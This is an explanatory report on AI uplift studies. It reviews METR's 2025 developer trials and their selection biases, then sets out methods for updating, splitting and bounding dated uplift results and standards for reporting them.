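METR began a new trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, of whom 10 had taken part before and 47 were new. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects, using the latest tools. In February, METR (2026) published these estimates, alongside the earlier one:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025: all 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
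| Late 2025: 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025: 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither group's result establishes a speedup. The change between rounds is a little clearer, since a rough calculation from the intervals suggests that chance alone would produce a shift as large as +19% to −18% about one time in 40. The difference between returning and new developers could easily be due to chance.

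Only ten of the original 16 developers returned, and in the first round AI may have slowed them down more or less than it slowed the other six. Comparing those ten developers' results from both rounds would be fairer than comparing their second-round results with the first-round results of all 16.

METR considers its new data an unreliable measure of AI's current effect, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

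### When people won't work without AI

The trial required developers to do about half of their submitted tasks without AI, and a growing number didn't want to. One of the original developers was torn when invited back, wanting to help with the research but saying, "I really like using AI!" Becker and colleagues had already heard from one participant in 2025 who said they probably wouldn't join another round for this reason.

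Developers who did join the study could still withhold tasks, and in METR's surveys, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Random assignment can't correct for developers withholding tasks, because they do so before the tasks are assigned. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time on 40 of them and makes no difference on the other 60, so it saves 20% of the developer's time overall. If the developer withholds 30 of the 40 tasks on which AI helps, the trial will find a saving of about 7%. That estimate would be correct for the submitted tasks but too low for the developer's work as a whole.

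METR therefore thinks that its estimates probably understate the speedup. This inference relies on developers' forecasts, because they withheld tasks on which they *expected* AI to help. In the first trial, those forecasts were too optimistic overall but contained some information, since AI didn't slow developers down on the tasks where they expected the largest savings. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside reanalysis of the second round, shows a similar pattern. AI saved an estimated 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others.

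TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing, and that those missing resembled the most favourable ones in the data. This raised the overall saving from 6% to 20%. The result roughly indicates how much selection might matter, but it isn't an upper limit. The missing tasks may include many like the one that would take 20 hours by hand, and data on the submitted tasks can't show what AI would have saved on those.

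The missing developers are a particular problem for studying elicitation skill. Developers who benefit most from AI have the strongest reason to refuse to work without it, so the trial probably lost some of its most skilled users. It may also have lost people who simply enjoy using AI. METR also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour between rounds, which probably made more people refuse, so the refusals don't measure how much AI had improved.

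Other problems arose after assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, the remaining tasks would make work without AI look too fast and the benefit of AI too small. Developers who worked on something else while an AI agent was running also found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. The times they reported could be too long or too short, depending on whether they counted the waiting time.

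### What changed between the rounds

Even without these problems, the two rounds would differ in too many ways to isolate skill.

| | Early 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Newer models |
| Tools | Mostly Cursor | More use of agents such as Claude Code and Codex |
| Elicitation skill | 44% had used Cursor before | Probably more practice, but no comparable measure |
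| Participants | 16 developers | 10 of the 16, plus 47 new ones |
| Projects | Large and mature | More varied, including smaller and newer ones |
| Tasks | Chosen by developers | Chosen by developers, many of whom withheld some |
| Pay | $150 an hour | $50 an hour |

The ten returning developers provide the closest thing to a clean comparison, because the same people were measured at both dates. But between those dates they got better models and different tools, had more time to practise, and may have submitted different kinds of tasks. Better models could explain the change from +19% to −18% even if the developers had learned nothing. The change could also reflect a good deal of learning, or developers getting slower at working without AI.

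The gap between returning and new developers doesn't measure the value of experience with AI either. The returning developers had already spent weeks using AI in a study, but the new developers had probably been using it on their own, and the two groups worked on different projects. Becker and colleagues had suggested that AI might help more on small, new projects. These were more common among the new developers, yet that group had the smaller estimated saving. The intervals are so wide that there may be no real difference between the groups.

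### METR's change of direction

In response, METR looked for other study designs. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding the ones that suit AI, but it would be less realistic than having them work on their own projects. Assigning each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole study would also stop them from choosing tasks according to whether AI might be forbidden. But more developers would refuse to take part, because some would have to give up AI entirely, and the study would need a larger sample.

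METR is also considering evidence that doesn't require anyone to stop using AI, including records of people's work with coding agents. Its *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) treats the time saved on such work as a soft upper bound on real uplift, partly because people with AI take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, saving ten hours on an unnecessary dashboard adds very little to what a person achieves.

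In May, METR (2026) reported a survey of 349 technical workers. The median respondent claimed that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded, and made them three times as fast. On one of the questions about value, the median was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. Respondents gave both answers in one sitting, so the 2025 figure relies on memory and the pair is not a repeated measurement. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains in value. METR hopes to survey the same people again, which would at least show whether the gains they forecast match the gains they later report.

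METR's *Notes*, a list of its less formal research, include no further randomised trial of developers up to mid-November 2026, although METR publishes its main studies separately. Repeating the trial may also keep getting harder, because as AI takes over more of the work, doing a task without it takes relatively longer and the no-AI half of the study becomes more expensive.

### Designs that could isolate skill

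One solution is to keep an old tool in the new study. Researchers could randomly assign each task to no AI, to Cursor with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or to a current agent. Comparing the two AI conditions would show how much the newer tools add for today's developers. If developers gained more from the old tool than similar developers had gained on similar tasks in early 2025, better models couldn't be the reason. The reason could be greater skill with AI or weaker skill without it. Including some of the same standard tasks in both rounds would help separate these two explanations by showing whether unaided work had become slower.

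This requires planning, because the old model has to remain available and the software around it has to stay the same. People may also be out of practice with the old tool, or have habits that suit newer ones, so they could do poorly with it even if they had learned something.

Following the same people prevents changes in who takes part from affecting the comparison, but it can't separate the effect of greater skill from that of better models unless some work is also done with the old tools. The study also needs to measure skill at both dates, before assignment, and pay enough to keep people who have come to depend on AI. Researchers should record who refuses to return and, if possible, get forecasts for the tasks that participants withhold.

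A team could also forbid AI on 20% of tasks instead of 50%. More people might then agree to take part and submit their whole list of tasks. If times vary equally in both conditions, the study would need about 56% more tasks for the same precision, but the reduction in selection may justify that.

The dispute over Cursor calls for a different experiment. *On METR's AI Coding RCT* suggests repeating the trial with people who have already used such tools full-time for at least a few weeks. That would show the uplift for experienced users, but people who choose to use a tool that much may differ in other ways. A more convincing trial would recruit developers with little experience of these tools, randomly assign half to practise with a current one for 100 hours, and then give everyone the same mixture of AI and no-AI tasks. At $50 an hour, the practice would cost $5,000 a person. If the practised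 half saved more time with AI and were no slower without it, their greater uplift would have come from the practice.

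## Updating or extending a dated result

Someone who has to rely on a result from a year or two ago can rarely wait for the trial to be repeated. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a study with people needs new participants each time, so it can't simply be rerun on the latest model as a benchmark can. But we can often estimate how the uplift has changed since the original study, or at least identify what we can't learn from the old result.

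If someone has repeated the study, the first thing to check is whether the two results differ by more than chance. For example, two studies with 200 participants each might find uplifts of 8 and 16.8 points, where scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The 95% interval for the change would run from about 1 to 17 points, so even a doubling would be only just distinguishable from no change.

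A fall in uplift needs especially careful interpretation. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals did. One reason is that researchers are more likely to publish an estimate that chance has inflated. A smaller uplift the second time may therefore mean only that the first estimate was too high.

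### Splitting a change in uplift

Uplift can change because the model changes, because users become more or less skilled, or because the control group's scores change. An invented example shows how to separate the first two. With the old model, low-skill users gain 5 points and high-skill users 20, and 20% of users are high-skill. With the new model, they gain 12 and 24 points, and 40% of users are high-skill. The average uplifts for each combination of model and skill mix are:

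| | Old skill mix (20% high-skill) | New skill mix (40% high-skill) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 8.0 | 11.0 |
| New model | 14.4 | 16.8 |

The two studies observed only the 8.0 and the 16.8, a difference of 8.8 points. Changing the model first gives:

model part = 14.4 − 8.0 = 6.4

skill part = 16.8 − 14.4 = 2.4

Changing the skill mix first gives:

skill part = 11.0 − 8.0 = 3.0

model part = 16.8 − 11.0 = 5.8

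The order matters because skill adds less with the new model. High-skill users gain 15 points more than low-skill users with the old model and 12 points more with the new one. Moving 20% of users from low to high skill therefore raises the average gain by 3.0 points with the old model and 2.4 with the new one. The 0.6-point difference depends on both changes, so it can't be attributed to either one alone, however much data is available.

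It is clearest to publish the whole table and attribute 5.8 to 6.4 of the 8.8 points to the model and 2.4 to 3.0 to skill. Averaging the two orders gives 6.1 and 2.7, which is convenient for a summary but only a convention. Sometimes one order suits the decision better. A developer that wants to know what a new model would do for its present users should change the model first, and an employer that will train its staff now and upgrade later should change skill first.

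The choice makes little difference in this example, but it can matter a lot. In the previous table of invented gains, the model that follows long instructions well gives low-skill users 8 points and high-skill users 38. With 40% high-skill users, average uplift would be 20 points, a rise of 12. The change in skill accounts for 6 of those 12 points if the model changes first, but only 3 if skill changes first.

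These calculations assume that the control group scored the same in both studies, say 50 points. That is increasingly doubtful. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that search engines now include AI features and that people use AI to write online content, so a control group can get help from AI without opening a chatbot. Suppose this raises the control group's score to 53, while the AI group's score stays at 66.8. Measured uplift is then 13.8 points, and the full split, with the model changed first, is:

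change in uplift = model part + skill part − rise in control score = 6.4 + 2.4 − 3.0 = 5.8

Anyone who looked only at the uplift would underestimate how much better people now do with AI. Expert D described this to Paskov and colleagues as a "boiling frog" problem, in which gradual changes in the reference point hide large changes in absolute capability.

One response is to hold the control condition fixed, for instance by limiting people to the kind of online resources available in 2023. This measures how much AI has added since then, whereas a control group with today's search engines shows what a chatbot adds to what people already have. A study could include both control groups. However, the 2023 conditions can never be reproduced exactly, because switching off a search engine's AI answers doesn't remove AI-written pages from its results.

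The split is also less clear if relying on AI has made people worse at working alone, because that could lower both groups' scores.

### Data that make the split possible

The most direct way to fill in another cell of the table is to include the old model in the new study, as suggested earlier for software developers. In the invented example, the group with the old model would show an uplift of about 11 points. The 5.8-point gap between the two AI groups would measure the model part, and random assignment would keep differences between participants from biasing it.

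The skill part lacks this protection because it compares the old model's uplift among people recruited in different years. The later participants may know more about the subject or be more motivated, in which case the 3.0 points would include those effects too.

The skill part is also much harder to measure precisely. With a standard deviation of 20 points, a study needs about 190 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the 5.8-point difference between models. Detecting a 3-point change in the old model's uplift would take about 1,400 people in each group of both studies, and the old study can no longer be enlarged. If it had 200 participants, its estimate has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, and the margin for the skill part can't be smaller than that, however large the new study is. For most teams, retesting the old model will produce a useful estimate of the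 model part but only a rough one of the skill part.

This design works only if the old model is still available. The researchers who spoke to Paskov and colleagues suggested that developers guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study, label each version and its configuration, and let researchers use old versions in secure environments without releasing them publicly. The archive also needs to include the system prompt, safety filters and tools, since changing any of these can alter the result. Archiving is easier when the model's weights are public, because researchers can keep their own copy. If the old model is gone, researchers could use another with a similar score on the task, but the substitute may respond quite differently to a vague prompt.

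To estimate the skill mix at both dates, researchers need to give participants the same skill test with the same model. If participants use whichever chatbot is current, their scores will rise as chatbots improve, and part of that improvement will look like skill. When the old study used only a questionnaire, a new team can give its participants both that questionnaire and a better test. Comparing the two sets of results gives the team some idea of how skilled the original participants were, provided that the relationship between questionnaire answers and test scores hasn't changed much.

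Studying the same people each time separates the effect of learning from the effect of new users arriving. However, returning participants have already practised the task, and they may be keener than those who drop out. Adding new recruits to each study helps researchers notice these effects. If returning participants do better than new recruits with similar experience of AI, their earlier participation or the loss of less keen members may explain the difference.

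Stored transcripts are useful even without new participants. Paskov and colleagues report that these studies produce unusually rich logs, including prompts, intermediate outputs, tool use and revisions. If the original team kept the logs and got participants' permission to store and reuse their conversations, researchers can run the participants' opening messages on the new model and grade the answers. This gives an early indication of the value in the table's 14.4 cell, though it measures only the quality of the advice.

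### Reweighting to a new skill mix

When a new study isn't possible, researchers can update an old result by combining its gains with the present skill mix:

updated uplift = sum, over all skill levels, of (new share of users × old gain)

For the old model in the invented example, this gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20, or 11 points. The interviewees who mentioned reweighting to Paskov and colleagues meant it to correct for imbalance or dropout within a study, but the arithmetic is much the same. Reweighting updates only the users, so it can help estimate, for example, whether a model that people have already downloaded will become more useful as they learn, but it can't show what a newer model would add.

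Reweighting a result requires the gain at each skill level, which a published average doesn't provide. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that teams share data on individual participants and report results for subgroups. This is mainly meant to let others combine studies, but the same data would also allow reweighting.

The method assumes that people at a given skill level today would gain as much as people at that level did in the old study. This could be wrong even if the skill test is good. If most high-skill users were programmers in 2023 and many are now nurses, the two groups may differ in what they know and how they check answers.

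The precision of a reweighted estimate also depends heavily on how many skilled people the old study included. If 40 of its 200 participants were high-skill, reweighting to a population that is 40% high-skill would widen the margin of error only slightly, from 5.5 points either way to about 6.2. If only 10 were high-skill, the margin would be about 10.5 points, because those 10 people would have to represent 40% of the population.

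If nobody in the old study had reached a given skill level, reweighting fails because there is no measured gain at that level to multiply by its new share. Researchers could extrapolate from the gains at lower levels, but the answer would depend on the shape of the curve they assumed. Gains might level off, or they might jump once people learned to give the model the right files. A study of complete novices therefore can't be reweighted to show what the same people would achieve after six months of practice.

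The most skilled users today may do things that nobody in an older study did, such as supervising several AI agents at once. Putting them in that study's "high-skill" category would probably underestimate what they gain, and the error is easy to miss when the label stays the same.

An inaccurate skill measure causes a further error. The earlier invented questionnaire classified three-quarters of each group correctly, so people labelled high-skill appeared to gain 11.4 points and the rest 6.2. When the true high-skill share rises from 20% to 40%, the share labelled high-skill rises only from 35% to 45%. Reweighting by those labels gives an average gain of 8.5 points instead of 11, missing most of the increase in the average.

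### Bounding future uplift

Future users aren't available to test, but researchers can test people who already have some of the skill that others may acquire. They can also test the model by itself. For the old model in the invented example, the results might be:

| Estimate | Uplift | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Typical users now | 8 | All future learning |
| Users after a prompting course | 17 | Months of practice, and anything the course doesn't teach |
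| Expert users | 20 | Techniques nobody has found yet, and how many people will reach this level |
| Model alone, with specialists' prompts | 20 | Knowledge that users add, and mistakes they make in using the answer |

None of these is a strict upper limit. The figure for trained users is better treated as a low estimate of what motivated people could achieve. The model-alone figure (the model's score of 70 minus the control group's 50) can be too high or too low. For practical work, a high score on written questions may greatly overstate what a novice could do.

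Based on these figures, the old model's uplift could rise to between 17 and 20 points if most people learned what the best users already know. A team then has to allow for new techniques. *STREAM (ChemBio)* says developers should state how a model's performance might improve over the next three to six months as elicitation techniques and tools develop. For models with published weights, they should also look 12 to 24 months ahead. To meet this criterion in full, a report must also explain the prediction and estimate when a model in the same family might reach an important risk threshold.

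The standard includes an invented example in which a developer expects users to get about 1.3 times the performance within three to four months. Such a factor is easy to misapply, because a 30% improvement in performance can more than double the uplift. If the model-alone score rose from 70 to 91 while the control group stayed at 50, the available uplift would rise from 20 points to 41. Forecasters should therefore state whether the factor applies to performance or to uplift.

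All of this concerns one model. The cheapest first step in assessing a successor is to run the new model alone on the old task, with good prompts, and compare its score with the old model's.

### What a report needs to state

A later reader can do these calculations only if the original report contains the necessary details. The 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* are for benchmark tests of AI models, and it warns that meeting them isn't sufficient for an uplift study. An appendix gives provisional guidance on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. The standard assesses only the reporting, so a report can meet every criterion and still describe a badly designed study. The following items come from the criteria and the appendix:

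| What to state | How it helps a later reader |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, active safeguards and whether it matches the public release | Shows which model a repeat study would need |
| Prompts, tools and limits on computing resources | Makes the model-alone score reproducible |
| How the team recruited participants, their subject knowledge, AI experience and AI training | Helps to estimate the old skill mix |
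| What the control group could use, and how the team checked for forbidden AI use | Helps to separate changes in the control group |
| Time allowed and incentives | Shows whether a repeat would ask for similar effort |
| What evidence would have changed the conclusion, and whether the team registered this beforehand | Makes it harder to reinterpret the result later |

The appendix lists participants' AI experience among the details teams should disclose, but not separate results for more and less experienced users. Anyone updating the result needs those separate results, with the number of people at each experience level and the scores of both the AI group and the control group. The report should also include the skill test and its scoring rules, the dates of the study and the conditions for using its transcripts.

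Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developers must put all the required information in a single document, even if some of it is available elsewhere. This is sensible, since a linked page may have changed or disappeared three years later. If details of a biology study are too sensitive to publish, developers can give them to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, which then confirms in the report that it has seen them. That body would also need to keep the details if someone is to update the result later.

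### When to run a new study

It is best to decide what would justify a new study before the first one ends, while nobody has an interest in defending its result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that reports state when readers should not extrapolate the findings and what follow-up studies are needed. A numerical trigger makes this more definite. In the invented example, if p is the high-skill share of users, average uplift is:

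old model: 5 + 15p

new model: 12 + 12p

If the developer adds safeguards at an uplift of 15 points, the old model reaches the threshold when two-thirds of users are high-skill, and the new model when a quarter are. If a survey finds that 40% of users are high-skill, the new model is therefore past the threshold but the old one is not. The developer should set its trigger well below the calculated share, to allow for errors in the estimates and for the time a new study takes. If it is worried about a few very capable people, it should base the trigger on high-skill users' gain instead of the average gain.

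Other changes that should prompt at least a check are:

- A new model does much better than the old one on the same task without a user.
- Newer models no longer make the mistakes that explained the old result. This has already happened for molecular cloning in the 2025 laboratory trial, according to the later analysis of its transcripts.
- The product gains tools or memory that do work users had to do before, or the developer removes safeguards or publishes the model's weights.
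- The control group's tools change enough that people without a chatbot can get similar help elsewhere.
- The result reaches an expiry date set in advance, in case nobody has noticed the other changes.

To check a dated result without a full trial, researchers could start by running the old opening messages on the new model, which might take a few days. If the answers are no better and users' skill has changed little, the old result may still be adequate. If the answers are much better, a trial is worth running and should begin soon. The laboratory trial took place in the summer of 2025, and newer models were available by the time its results came out in 2026. According to the guidelines, AI systems change faster than conventional experiments can keep up with.

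### Unknown future skill and unfalsifiable claims

An estimate that allows for future users' skill depends on a forecast, and forecasts can be badly wrong. Forecasters expected much higher success rates in the laboratory trial than either group achieved. But a decision often doesn't require a precise forecast. In the invented example, the developer needs to know only whether the high-skill share is likely to pass two-thirds for the old model or a quarter for the new one. If the developer's threshold were 30 points, neither model would reach it at any skill mix, so the developer wouldn't need to forecast the mix.

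That reasoning covers only the levels of skill that the study measured. If people discover a technique that raises the best users' gain from 20 points to 40, the old calculation no longer applies. Nobody can rule this out in advance, so there is reason to keep checking what the best users can do. If forecasts cover only three to six months, the developer can also soon compare each one with what happened and improve the next.

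The other objection, which seems stronger, is that no finding of zero uplift could count against the claim that a model is dangerous if researchers can always say that people will become more skilled later. A company could dismiss null results in the same way to defend its claim that its product makes staff more productive.

A claim that people may get better at using a model needs to be specific enough to be proved wrong. For example, it could predict that after 100 hours of practice, novices with the model will score at least 5 points higher than similar novices without it. To test this, a team can train the participants, check with a skill test that the training worked, and then measure the uplift.

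A non-significant result wouldn't show that the model makes no difference. The guidelines suggest considering an equivalence test, in which researchers choose the smallest difference that would matter and test whether the true difference is smaller. Here the team only needs to rule out an uplift of 5 points or more. If the model makes no difference and the standard deviation is 20 points, the team would need about 400 participants for an 80% chance of ruling out that uplift with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

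*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state what evidence could have falsified their conclusions, and whether they registered this publicly or with a credible third party before testing. In its hypothetical example, a model moves to a higher risk level if it meets at least three of five conditions, one of which is an uplift of at least 30 percentage points for novices. The minimum requirement emphasises results that would have raised the risk level. Someone who expects uplift to appear later should also state which result would persuade them that it won't.

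If a well-run study rules out an important uplift for novices in 2025, that finding still holds for those novices even if later, more skilled users gain more. If practised users in a later trial also gain less than 5 points, anyone who predicted a larger gain can't keep blaming a lack of practice without saying how much practice would be enough. They can still argue that a better model would help, but that separate claim needs its own test.
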